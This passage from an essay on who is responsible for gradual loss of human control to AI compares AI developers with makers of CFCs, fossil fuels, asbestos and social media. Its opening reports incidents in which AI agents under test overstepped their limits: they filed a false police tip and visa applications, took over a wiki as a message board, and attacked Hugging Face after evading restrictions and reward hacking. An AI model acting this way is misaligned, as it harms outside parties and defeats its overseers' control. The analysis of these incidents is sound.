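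Anthropic found the tip and the applications itself by reviewing records of what its agents had done. Nobody outside the company had traced them to it. The Philadelphia police called the delay unacceptable. Most of it came before Anthropic discovered the tip, which took 72 days, and reporting it took another nine. The State Department learned of the first visa application about five months after the model had filed it. Anthropic stopped the test responsible, added a check to future tests and switched off Claude's internet access in all internal testing until it could show that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

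Outsiders did trace one other case to a developer. A group called the Nightingale Collective found about 18,000 posts by AI agents on a little-known German wiki, which the agents had taken over and used as a message board. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported that the agents described themselves as coming from OpenAI and that OpenAI confirmed the incident. The investigators' work would have been much harder if the agents had not named their maker.

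### What the White House ordered

Anthropic published its findings on 9 October. The same day the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, declared that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, which its leaders said was "not optional". They told Anthropic to be fully open with the public and the affected organisations. They expected every company to cooperate with federal and state law enforcement and to add safeguards against a repeat. Kahn judged this the closest the Trump administration had come to requiring anything of the AI laboratories, because everything before it had been voluntary in name.

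The officials did not define an incident, set a deadline in days or name a penalty. At its first official meeting on 15 October, the task force discussed no new laws or rules, but it assigned one of its leaders, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, to build a system through which laboratories would report breaches and similar problems, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Later the task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Limiting liability may well produce more reports, but a company that reports a failure may also face fewer consequences for it.

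Even so, the order gave one part of the threat a clearer owner. Developers could already search their records and stop their own tests. They now also have a stated duty to report what they find and make amends, though the duty is weak because it has no known penalty.

### Evidence about escape, and about little else

The incidents are the best evidence for the argument because they support premise 4, the claim that developers can change the product. Once the companies understood what had happened, OpenAI could lock away the model and Anthropic could disconnect its agents from the internet. No pharmaceutical company can do anything comparable about resistant bacteria.

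These cases give less support to the other half of that premise, that developers know most about the risks. Developers have the best access to the evidence, but in these cases they were slow to look at it or understand it. OpenAI's staff saw a warning, but its meaning did not reach the people who needed it, and the company then learned from its victim that its own agents were responsible. Anthropic held a record of the false tip for ten weeks before anyone there noticed it. A reporting duty helps only with what a company has found, so a rule that also required companies to look for such evidence would do more.

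The larger difficulty is that these incidents all happened while developers were testing their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic were developer, operator and user at once, which seldom happens once a model is on sale. Each incident also had a date, an identifiable victim and a trail of records, and it ended when the company stopped the test. Displacement has none of these features. If a hundred thousand firms each hand a little more of their work to AI this year, no single event raises an alarm, there are no credentials to revoke, and the records are scattered among the firms. It would also be unclear what to disclose, because no one has done anything they weren't supposed to. One Senate bill would count "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets" as an AI incident, but someone would still have to decide when an erosion had become significant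 and whose model had caused it.

The incidents do bear on accumulation, in which many smaller failures weaken society before a shock. They are the sort of precursor events that Boin and colleagues look for in a creeping crisis, and OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot". If developers miss their own agents' misconduct for weeks, operators with fewer specialists and poorer records probably miss more of it. But each repair dealt with one failure at one company, and the order of 9 October calls for more repairs of that kind. Nobody has the job of assessing the failures together, although officials could use the reporting system to do so.

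### Machines that surprise their makers

The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised a different objection in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which challenges the knowledge and control that premise 4 attributes to developers. He argued that people can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and influence its behaviour. The maker of an ordinary machine can do both, and responsibility passes to the operator once the operator takes over the machine and understands how it works. But a machine that learns acts on rules that it picked up from experience and no programmer wrote. Neither the maker nor the operator can fully predict it, so for some of its actions nobody meets these conditions. Matthias did not think giving up such machines was realistic, and he concluded that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close the gap.

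Today's language models fit his description only in part. Developers usually freeze a model's parameters before release, so unlike his machines, it does not keep learning. But training produces behaviour that nobody specified, and OpenAI could truthfully say that no human had directed its agents to build a message board or attack Hugging Face.

The usual reply is that anyone who chooses to release or run a system known to be unpredictable can be held responsible for that choice. They need to foresee the kind of harm it could cause, which they can do without predicting the particular event. The owner of a tiger, for example, knows that it may bite someone, even though he cannot say whom or when.

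The reply works well against OpenAI. The company had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test and set the agents tasks that might have had no solution. It also knew about reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high score by some means its designers did not intend, and its report mentions research on this from a decade earlier. Some of its staff had seen agents evade their restrictions in May. It was predictable that the agents would try to cheat, even if attacking Hugging Face was a surprising way to do it. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity, rejected the description of the agent as rogue. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said in Stokel-Walker (2026), *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*.

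The reply has limits because it makes a developer answerable for taking a risk, and some risks are reasonable. A developer that tested carefully, restricted what the model could do and published the remaining dangers might still cause harm without deserving blame. That would leave a gap in responsibility, but the same gap exists when any careful maker of a useful and dangerous product causes harm, and it has little to do with the machine's ability to learn.

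California has dealt with the objection by statute, effectively preventing companies from using Matthias's conclusion in court. In lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by AI, Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used the system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The law removes one defence, but the injured person must still prove the rest of the claim. Defendants can still bring evidence that they did not cause the harm, that it was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault. The law also treats developers, modifiers and users alike, so it does not single out the developer, and it covers only civil claims in one state. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acted by itself. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that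 an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and that under current law "no one could be liable", as Stanciuc reported. Paul Ohm of Georgetown University was more hopeful at Hawley's hearing, and thought that consumer protection law and state tort law (the law of civil wrongs) could adapt.

For gradual loss of control, the responsibility gap is something of a distraction, because both the objection and the replies concern machines that surprise their makers. Accumulation would include some such surprises, but displacement can happen without any. A model that handles insurance claims exactly as the developer advertised and the insurer hoped still removes a reason for the insurer to employ people, and no court has to ask whether the model acted autonomously. Any responsibility missing in such a case is missing because so many parties contribute to the harm, and a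 rule like California's does not address that.

### If one developer holds back

Even if developers fully understand and control their models, each controls only its own. If one developer released a weaker model, or sold fewer services that replace workers, a competitor might supply what it withheld. The developer would then lose customers, and the trend would continue much as before.

How much AI use would continue depends on how easily customers can switch. If a developer with 40% of the business market, Menlo's estimate for Anthropic, stopped selling altogether and rivals picked up nine-tenths of its work, total use of AI would fall by only 4%. If they picked up half, it would fall by 20%, though the company would give up all its sales in either case. Rivals would probably pick up closer to nine-tenths of routine office work, which several companies' models can do, and closer to half of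 the tasks that only the best model can manage.

Rivalry between countries makes it even harder to hold back. At Hawley's hearing, Senator Joni Ernst said that the United States must keep innovating and not fall behind China, and Senator Rick Scott argued much the same. A government that thinks this way will hesitate to slow its own developers, and each developer can point to the government's position as a reason to continue.

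Companies have used the objection to excuse too much. A contributor remains a cause even if the others would have done the damage without it, as with the seven factories around the lake. A developer also cannot be sure that a rival will replace it fully or at once, and a year's delay could give schools, employers and tax authorities time to adjust. Some developers appear willing to wait. EconoTimes reported in December 2026 that Anthropic was putting off its next frontier training run until at least January 2027. It is too soon to tell whether competitors will use the pause to catch up, but Meta had announced less than two months earlier that it had reached the frontier.

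The argument's first premise, that there are few developers, matters most here. Six companies might agree to slow down together, which thousands could hardly do. If the three largest suppliers in Menlo's estimate held back together, their customers would have to turn to companies that now serve 12% of the market, and replacement would take much longer. Leaders of the large laboratories have publicly called for slower development and privately discussed a joint safety body, according to International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026). Daws reports that the Super Intelligence Force may let the industry set up an organisation to regulate itself.

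A body of that kind could gain a power that no single developer has. But its planned subject is safety and security standards, and a model can meet all of them and still take over the work that gives people their influence. The accord of September 2026 divides responsibility even more narrowly. The companies that signed it declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each of them could keep that promise while their customers collectively came to depend less on people every year.

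## Earlier slow harms whose makers were known

Companies make the antibiotics that drive bacterial resistance, and every well that drains an aquifer has an owner. There are people and companies behind both threats, as there are behind AI, even though AI seems different because companies build the AI itself but not the bacteria or the aquifers. Industry has caused other slow harms more directly, with refrigerants, fuels and building materials. Anyone could find out who made those products, yet only some of the harms stopped.

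### Antibiotics and wells

*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, a 2024 study in *The Lancet*, attributes 1.14 million deaths in 2021 to resistant bacteria. These patients would probably have lived if the usual drugs had worked. The figure rises to 4.71 million if it includes patients with resistant infections who might have died even if their infections had been treatable. Between 1990 and 2021, deaths from resistance fell by more than half among children under five but rose by more than 80% among people over 70. The study forecasts 1.91 million attributable deaths in 2050. The total from 2025 to 2050 could exceed 39 million, according to CIDRAP's *Study forecasts more than 39 million deaths from antimicrobial resistance by 2050*.

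The contributors to antibiotic resistance are easy to list. In the book edited by Boin and colleagues, Alina Engström describes doctors who prescribe antibiotics just in case, farmers who use them to make animals grow faster, and governments that regulate both too weakly. Each has a reason to carry on. A doctor's first duty is to the patient in the room, and a farmer who gives up growth promoters may lose business to one who still uses them.

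Even a very good new antibiotic may sell poorly, because doctors should keep it in reserve so that bacteria do not become resistant to it. The American company Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic in 2018 and filed for bankruptcy the next year. Engström reports that drug companies turned to more profitable medicines, and that nobody discovered a new class of antibacterial drugs between 1987 and 2011. Making manufacturers pay for resistance might drive out the few that still develop antibiotics.

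No contributor could stop antibiotic resistance alone, either. Engström describes how a resistant strain of *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that infects hospital patients, spread through New York in the early 2000s, turned up in France in 2005 and caused a major outbreak in Israel in 2006. The Israeli health ministry had no system for detecting the strain or intervening, so a group of infection specialists met, shared data and worked out a response. Engström argues that people can usually find an owner for an outbreak like this one, but then overlook the causes that outbreaks share. In 2024 the members of the United Nations promised to cut deaths associated with resistance by 10% by 2030, but no international body can enforce the promise.

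Hydrologists led by Scott Jasechko studied records from about 170,000 wells in 1,693 aquifers and reported in *Nature* in 2024 that the fall in water levels had sped up over the past four decades in 30% of the world's regional aquifers. India alone has around 20 million wells. A farmer who pumps less mostly leaves more water for the neighbours, and Texas law generally lets landowners take whatever they can pump from under their own land.

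Some aquifers do have an owner. The Geneva aquifer lies under both Switzerland and France, and its level fell sharply in the 1960s and 1970s. In 1978 authorities on both sides agreed to manage it through a joint commission, limit pumping, charge for it and refill the aquifer with river water. They did not have to establish who made the aquifer or who was to blame for draining it. It helped that the aquifer had few users, most of them public water suppliers.

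Like these threats, AI has known contributors. It differs in having only a few frontier developers, who can still change a model after release if they run it on their own servers.

### The chemicals that thinned the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that chemists developed around 1930 for refrigerators. Manufacturers later put them in spray cans, air conditioners and plastic foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which protects people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

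Five companies made CFCs in the United States, and around twenty made most of the world's supply. DuPont was the largest, with about half of American production and a quarter of the world's. It said in the 1970s that it would stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they were dangerous, but it opposed regulation for more than a decade. It also cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when new rules looked unlikely.

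In 1985, British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman told senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Within three weeks, a scientific panel organised by NASA reported that ozone was also declining over populated areas, and DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Governments later turned the cuts into a ban, which took effect in 1996 for rich countries and 2010 for developing ones, with a few exemptions.

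DuPont's critics say it changed its mind because it hoped to profit from the substitutes, which is at least partly right. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the company was well placed to sell the more expensive chemicals that would replace them. But it could do so only if its competitors also had to give up CFCs, since few customers would pay more for a refrigerant while the cheap one was still on sale. The treaty removed that obstacle. It also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, so a manufacturer gained little by moving to one. From 1990, a fund paid for by richer countries helped poorer ones convert their factories.

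Governments could also check whether the ban was working, because CFCs can be measured in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. The ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Many of the first substitutes for CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments amended the treaty to reduce those too.

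The Montreal Protocol prevented harm without first settling who was to blame. Producers of ozone-depleting chemicals and their customers paid for the phase-out, with help from governments, but the producers did not compensate people who had developed skin cancer.

### Oil, gas and coal

A small number of companies also produce most of the world's fossil fuels. Carbon Majors, a database now run by the British think tank InfluenceMap, uses production records to link emissions to the companies that extracted the fuel. Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies* reports that the number of companies responsible for half of the year's emissions was down from 36 a year earlier and 38 five years earlier. Since the Industrial Revolution, 178 producers have accounted for 70% of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, and 22 of them for a third.

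These shares depend on what is counted. According to its website, Carbon Majors counts emissions from burning the products a company sells as well as those from its own operations, so a driver's exhaust counts towards the oil company's share. This is a reasonable way to trace where the carbon came from, but the driver, the car maker and the government that built the road also contributed. A similar database for AI would attribute to developers everything that customers did with their models.

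Even by this measure, having few producers has not stopped the harm from fossil fuels. Fossil fuel emissions reached 37.4 billion tonnes in 2024 and rose again in 2025. Of the 20 largest emitters in 2024, 16 were state-owned, and 17 were controlled by countries that opposed a plan to phase out fossil fuels. The five largest investor-owned companies, ExxonMobil, Chevron, Shell, ConocoPhillips and BP, together accounted for 5.5% of emissions. If American courts stopped all five from selling fuel, and nobody replaced them, about 94% of emissions would continue.

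The database has nevertheless helped people bring lawsuits. In 2015 Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide from Huaraz in Peru, sued the German energy company RWE. He feared that a glacial lake, swollen by warming, would flood his house. He wanted RWE to pay 0.47% of the cost of protecting the city, the share of historical industrial emissions that an early Carbon Majors study had attributed to the company.

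On 28 May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Hamm dismissed Lliuya's claim because it put the chance of a flood reaching his house within 30 years at only about 1%. But the judges accepted the principle that, under German property law, a large emitter may have to pay its share of protective measures, even for a house on another continent and before any damage has occurred. That principle goes further towards prevention than most liability does, although Lliuya received nothing and courts in other countries need not follow the ruling.

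American cities and states have had to argue for years about whether their climate cases can go ahead at all. Boulder, Colorado, and its surrounding county sued Suncor and ExxonMobil in 2018. The companies asked the Supreme Court to block the suit, and the justices heard the case on 5 October 2026. The Trump administration also wants the court to end the suit (Thakore and Kim, 2026, *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case*). Some justices seemed sceptical of the companies' broad constitutional arguments, according to Drugmand (2026, *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*), but Ford (2026, *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*) thought the result was hard to predict.

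In a climate case before the Supreme Court, the plaintiffs accuse oil companies of misleading the public about climate change and obstructing efforts to reduce emissions (Kusnetz, 2026, *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*). More than two dozen similar claims may depend on the Court's decision. The plaintiffs rely on what the companies said as well as what they sold. An AI developer that was honest about displacement would not be open to the same accusation.

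### Asbestos

Asbestos is a cheap, fireproof mineral fibre that builders and shipyards used for most of the twentieth century. People who inhale it may develop lung scarring or mesothelioma, a cancer that rarely has any other cause. The diseases usually appear decades after exposure, and mesothelioma can take 40 years or more. A British government study had documented the scarring among asbestos workers by 1930, and some American manufacturers knew of the danger in the 1930s and concealed it.

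Clarence Borel began installing insulation in 1936 and learned that he had asbestosis in 1969. He sued eleven manufacturers and died before the case ended. In 1973, 43 years after the British study, a federal appeals court upheld a judgment in his favour, ruling that the makers should have warned workers like him. American use of asbestos peaked that same year.

Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 while still profitable, because it expected many more injury claims than it could pay. More than 100 other companies have since gone bankrupt over asbestos claims. The research institute RAND estimated that about 730,000 Americans had filed claims by 2002, at a total cost of about $70 billion. Claimants received about 42 cents of each dollar, and most of the rest went to legal costs. As the main manufacturers went bankrupt, lawyers turned to firms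 with weaker links to asbestos, and RAND counted at least 8,400 defendants. Many claimants now depend on trusts set up by the bankrupt companies. The Johns-Manville trust has cut its payments to about 5% of the value it assigns to each claim.

The threat of lawsuits also helped drive American companies away from asbestos long before 2024, when the government banned the last type still in use. Britain completed its ban in 1999. But courts held the manufacturers responsible too late to prevent much of the harm. Neither lawsuits nor bans could protect people who had already inhaled the fibres, and mines in Russia, Kazakhstan, China and Brazil still supply more than a million tonnes of asbestos a year.

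### Social media and young users

American courts have moved faster against social media companies. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had committed thousands of violations, and set a $375 million penalty. The state had accused Meta of knowingly harming children's mental health and hiding what it knew about sexual exploitation on its platforms. In August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026).

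A day after the New Mexico verdict, a jury in Los Angeles found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The judge refused to overturn the $6 million award (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and both companies have appealed (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

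The largest case, which dozens of states brought against Meta in 2023, ended without a verdict when the company settled on 26 August 2026, in the second week of a trial in Oakland. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), the main agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and Texas reached a separate one worth more than $1 billion. Florida refused to join because its attorney general thought the terms were too weak.

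The settlement requires Meta to change its products as well as pay. Children will be limited to two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook combined, with compulsory pauses, and blocked from using them overnight unless a parent lifts the block. An independent auditor will check that Meta complies, according to CyberInsider. Most of the terms last ten years, but the daily limit and the overnight block last five. The California Attorney General's Office noted that the agreement still needed a court's approval.

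Its most unusual terms concern Meta's competitors. Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and MLex (2026) reports that the company may owe another $5 billion if other major platforms adopt the same safety changes. The time limit also falls to 60 minutes on each platform if Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube accept comparable terms (Georgia Attorney General's Consumer Protection Division, 2026). The states were trying to solve the problem that DuPont faced with CFCs, since a strict limit on Instagram alone might send teenagers to TikTok.

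Other companies have preferred to settle. All four did so with two teenagers before what would have been only the second trial with individual plaintiffs, and Bansal (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, reports that the terms are confidential. One long-time critic told Bansal that Snap, which owns Snapchat, feared what its internal documents would reveal. A confidential settlement pays the plaintiff, but other people cannot tell whether the company has agreed to change anything.

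By late 2026, two juries had found against social media companies, and the companies had settled most of the other big cases. It is too early to know whether the new limits will reduce harm to young people. But the outcome is better than in the asbestos cases, because the companies have to change their products while many of the people at risk are still children.

### Conditions for prevention

| Harm | Makers | Time before makers answered for it | Who paid | Result |
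|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | Around 20, one with a quarter of output | 13 years from first warning to treaty | Producers, customers and governments | Stopped at the source |
| Climate change | 32 linked to half of 2024 emissions | Still unresolved | Mostly the public and people harmed | Neither stopped nor compensated by producers |
| Asbestos disease | 11 in Borel's case, thousands of later defendants | 43 years from British study to Borel ruling | Manufacturers, insurers and trusts | Partly compensated, with bans late or missing |
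| Harm to young social media users | Four main defendants | 16 years from Instagram's launch to first verdicts | Mainly Meta, on the terms made public | Partly compensated, with new limits on design |

The waiting times begin at different kinds of event, so they are only a rough guide. Still, governments and courts could name the main makers in every case, and only in the first did this lead to a nearly complete stop. Four conditions helped there:

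- There were few enough makers for one set of rules to cover nearly all of them.
- A substitute did the same job, and the makers could earn a living from it.
- The harm had a measurable signature, which linked it to the product while there was still time to act.
- A treaty bound competitors in different countries at the same time.

The other cases suggest which of these matter most. Climate change has a measurable signature, several treaties and fairly concentrated producers. But for decades fossil fuels had no cheap substitute, and oil companies, unlike DuPont, depended on the harmful product for most of their income. Asbestos had substitutes and an unusually clear signature in mesothelioma, but the disease appeared decades after exposure, too late to prevent the injury, though it can still support a claim for compensation.

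Leaded petrol shows that a treaty is not always necessary. No global treaty required countries to stop selling it for cars, but the last one did so in 2021. This was nearly a century after the first sales. Few companies made the lead additive, refiners had other ways to improve fuel, and doctors could measure lead in children's blood. Each country that banned the additive protected its own children straight away, whatever its neighbours did. A country that banned CFCs by itself would have gained much less, because the gases spread around the world.

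These are a few famous cases, and they leave out any dangerous products that companies may have quietly withdrawn before anyone had a reason to sue. The conditions also affect one another. Countries sign a treaty more readily when there are few makers and a good substitute, so it is hard to say how much the treaty achieved by itself. Because there is only one clear success, and it has several possible explanations, the four conditions are more useful as questions to ask about AI than as a way to predict what will happen.

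### How AI compares

AI has at most a few dozen frontier developers, so it meets the first condition about as well as CFCs did. But refrigerator makers needed new CFCs for every refrigerator, whereas anyone with a copy of a model can make another for almost nothing. The number of companies that train models may therefore be a worse guide to who can supply them than the number of CFC plants was. People also disagree about how long the frontier will stay concentrated, and displacement does not require frontier models.

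A substitute for AI that displaces workers is much harder to find than a substitute for CFCs. The chemicals that replaced CFCs could cool food without destroying ozone because the cooling and the harm were separate effects of the same gas. But an insurer buys AI so that it needs fewer people to handle claims, and people lose influence because fewer of them are needed. Any substitute that did this job equally well would have the same effect.

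Developers could build tools that make workers more productive but leave the decisions to them. This may work, but only where customers want human judgement and for as long as they want it. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that teams of people and AI might also drift away from human values if that made them more competitive. A substitute is easier to imagine when the danger is escape. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers build "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals of its own. It could do some of an agent's work with less danger of escape, but it would be a poor replacement for customers who want an agent to book their travel or run their software.

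The developers' finances make the condition harder still to meet. DuPont could give up a product that earned 2% of its revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI, so they resemble oil companies in this respect. But Google and Meta have other large businesses to rely on.

Escape can leave a signature in server logs, as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face did, but there is no accepted measure of displacement. If the share of American national income paid to workers fell from 60% to 50% in ten years, statisticians would notice, but they would have to separate the effect of AI from those of trade, ageing and weaker unions. They would also have to show that people had lost influence as well as income.

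How precise the signature must be depends on its use. The negotiators in Montreal needed to know that CFCs as a group destroyed ozone, but not whose CFCs had done which damage, because the rules applied to every producer. Lliuya had to estimate one company's share, and Borel had to connect his disease to particular manufacturers. A study showing that AI in general was weakening people's influence could therefore justify government rules for all developers or all operators long before anyone had the much stronger evidence that courts would usually require in a suit against OpenAI.

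No treaty limits how far AI may displace people, and it is not obvious what such a treaty would measure. Governments could cap CFCs in tonnes. They could also cap the computing power used to train models, but a country might stay under that cap and still hand most of its office work to models it already had. Countries also have less reason to agree than they did on CFCs. None gained from a thinner ozone layer, whereas a government may expect to become richer or stronger by automating before its rivals do. Supporters of a treaty can answer that every population would eventually lose influence over its own government. Kulveit and colleagues' argument supports this, but officials who would gain power from the change may not see it as a loss.

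A smaller agreement might be easier to reach. Meta's settlement ties its strictest limits to what three competitors do, and a regulator could write similar terms for the few companies that supply most business AI in the United States. Each developer would accept a restriction, such as slower sales of agents that replace whole departments, only if the others did too. Such terms would ease developers' fear of losing customers to American rivals, but they would not bind developers in China, and a court could impose them only if there were first a lawsuit to settle.

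## How many operators disperse responsibility

A few dozen developers at most train the leading models, but the operators who put them to work include banks, hospitals, police forces, schools and shops, and they probably number in the millions. This is the basis of the main argument against treating developers as the owners of gradual loss of control:

1. Gradual loss of control would result from the sum of a very large number of deployments.
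2. Each deployment is lawful and useful to its operator.
3. No single deployment is necessary or sufficient for the outcome.
4. Therefore no one is responsible for the outcome.

Premises 1 and 3 describe displacement well. A single regional insurer would not noticeably change the share of national income paid to workers, whether it kept its claims staff or dismissed them. Premise 2 is true of most deployments today, although legislators can change what is lawful.

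Besides these premises, the conclusion requires the assumption that a party is responsible for an outcome only if its contribution was necessary or sufficient. The seven factories around the lake are a reason to reject that assumption, since each helped to kill the fish without meeting either condition.

### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the difficulty of holding any official morally responsible for the result of a modern government's decisions when so many officials contribute to them in such different ways. He thought the two usual answers, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming everybody together, distorted the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each official helped cause the outcome and could have acted otherwise.

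In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), a later essay on large organisations, Thompson discusses the excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have", which both operators and developers can make. The excuse shifts responsibility to the person who would have stepped in. But that person could make the same excuse, and so could the next, until nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore rejects it as a general defence, even when someone else really would have done it.

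Thompson also recommends describing the outcome more narrowly. It may be impossible to name one person who caused all the environmental damage from the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, but investigators have a better chance of finding out who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, nobody could say which official made citizens less influential, but the public could find out who ended human review of appeals at a benefits agency.

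This only partly solves the problem. Thompson accepts that even after investigators have blamed each person for their own mistakes, the harm may be far greater than those mistakes can account for. In displacement, most contributors would have made no mistake, so nearly all of the harm would be unaccounted for.

Computers add further difficulties. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computing, which Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) later re-examined for machine learning:

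- **Many hands.** One of Nissenbaum's cases was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Bad software, missing safety hardware and poor reporting of earlier accidents all contributed.
- **Bugs.** Developers can treat errors as an unavoidable feature of software, and so as nobody's fault.
- **The computer as scapegoat.** People can blame the machine as if it were a person, a defence that California's Assembly Bill 316 now restricts.
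- **Ownership without liability.** Companies can hold property rights in software while refusing responsibility for what it does.

Legislators could lower the last three barriers with better rules about software, but displacement would still involve many hands.

### Harm that appears only in the aggregate

In *TASRA*, the computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell (2023) base their classification of AI risks on accountability. They first ask whether a unified group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable for creating the technology that harmed society. If there is no such group, they classify the harm as diffusion of responsibility. They divide the remaining harms into five classes according to what the creators expected and intended, from products with an unexpectedly large impact to weapons that states use deliberately.

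Their real-world example of diffuse responsibility is the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies reacted to one another and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. People later reversed the damage. Responsibility was a little less diffuse than it first appeared, because American authorities later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, whose deceptive orders they said had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but other people had written the many other programs trading that day.

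Critch and Russell add two invented stories. In one, scientists release a free algorithm that predicts whether a person will be arrested. Employers use it to reject applicants, some of those rejected steal because they cannot find work, and police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate. The resulting arrests make its predictions more accurate. In the other story, which resembles gradual disempowerment, automated companies in industries such as construction, freight and manufacturing come to trade mainly with one another and no longer need to please human workers or customers. Living standards rise at first, most people who lose their jobs receive generous severance pay, and it is hard to tell when the arrangement becomes harmful.

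Whether a harm belongs in their first class, diffusion of responsibility, depends on how one counts the creators. Six rival AI companies are not a unified group, so harm from all their models together would belong there. But a critic could also examine each company separately, and if one foresaw the harm and carried on for profit, its conduct would fit another class, wilful indifference. Both descriptions could be true, so a threat may have no single culprit even though several contributors deserve blame.

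Economists have observed a milder kind of aggregate harm in simulations. Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported in the *American Economic Review* in 2020 that simple pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, although each was designed only to maximise its own profit. When one algorithm cut its price, its rival responded with a temporary price war, and then both gradually raised their prices again. The algorithms could not communicate, and nobody had programmed them to cooperate. Each one met its specification, so an inspector who tested it alone might have found nothing wrong.

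Other harms can't be seen by looking at one product at a time. Connor Toups and colleagues compared commercial AI services that did the same job, such as recognising speech or the emotion in a face, and reported in 2023 that every service failed some of the same people. Improvements to individual models rarely reduced the number of people whom every service failed. Speed can make such harms harder to stop. An article on AIhub argues that autonomous systems can act faster than people can intervene, while the law still assumes a sequence of human decisions.

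Responsibility can still be clear in a long supply chain. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* (Custers, Lahmann and Scott, 2025) gives the example of aircraft. If an engine fails, the airline can claim against the aircraft's manufacturer without finding out which supplier made the faulty part, and the manufacturer can then claim against the supplier. Gaps in responsibility are more likely between design, deployment and use, where the maker can blame the customer for misusing the product and the customer can blame a defect. With AI, it is often unclear what counts as misuse or a defect, because customers use the same model for so many purposes.

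### A thousand lenders

In a hypothetical market, a thousand lenders of equal size hand their credit decisions to AI models from three developers. The largest developer's model makes 50% of the decisions, and the other two make 30% and 20%. Each lender accounts for only 0.1%.

Each model wrongly refuses one in five seasonal workers who would have repaid a loan. Different models make their mistakes independently, but any one model refuses the same people whichever lender is using it. Suppose 100,000 creditworthy seasonal workers each apply to three lenders at random. If every lender had its own credit officers, who also made mistakes one time in five but made them independently, all three lenders would refuse about 800 of these workers (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%). Shared models produce a very different result:

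| Number of different models the three lenders use | Chance of this | Chance that all three lenders refuse | Workers refused everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 16% | 20% | 3,200 |
| Two | 66% | 4% | 2,640 |
| Three | 18% | 0.8% | 144 |

The total is about 6,000, more than seven times as many as before. No lender would notice, because each still refuses one in five of these workers, as its staff would have done, and its records do not include other lenders' decisions. Only someone who could follow applicants across lenders would discover the problem.

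So far, the example supports the argument that responsibility lies with the builders. A lender that used the largest developer's model would help only about 20 of the 6,000 workers by correcting its own mistakes. If the developer corrected the model, everyone who applied to at least one of its 500 customers would get a loan, and the number refused everywhere would fall to about 1,060. With half of the market, the developer could therefore remove more than four-fifths of the harm with a single update. Premise 3 is true of each lender, but most of the harm would not happen without this developer's errors. When many operators depend on the same few suppliers, and the harm comes from what they share, there may be only a few actors whose choices make much difference.

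The developer has less control if the lenders set the goals. Suppose the models only estimate each applicant's chance of defaulting, and each lender decides how much risk to accept. Most lenders refuse anyone with more than a 5% chance of defaulting, and many seasonal workers have a 6% chance. These workers will struggle to borrow even if every estimate is correct. The largest developer still supplies half of the estimates, but it does not decide any of the applications. It could refuse to serve lenders with strict limits, but that would overrule a judgement that people normally expect a bank to make.

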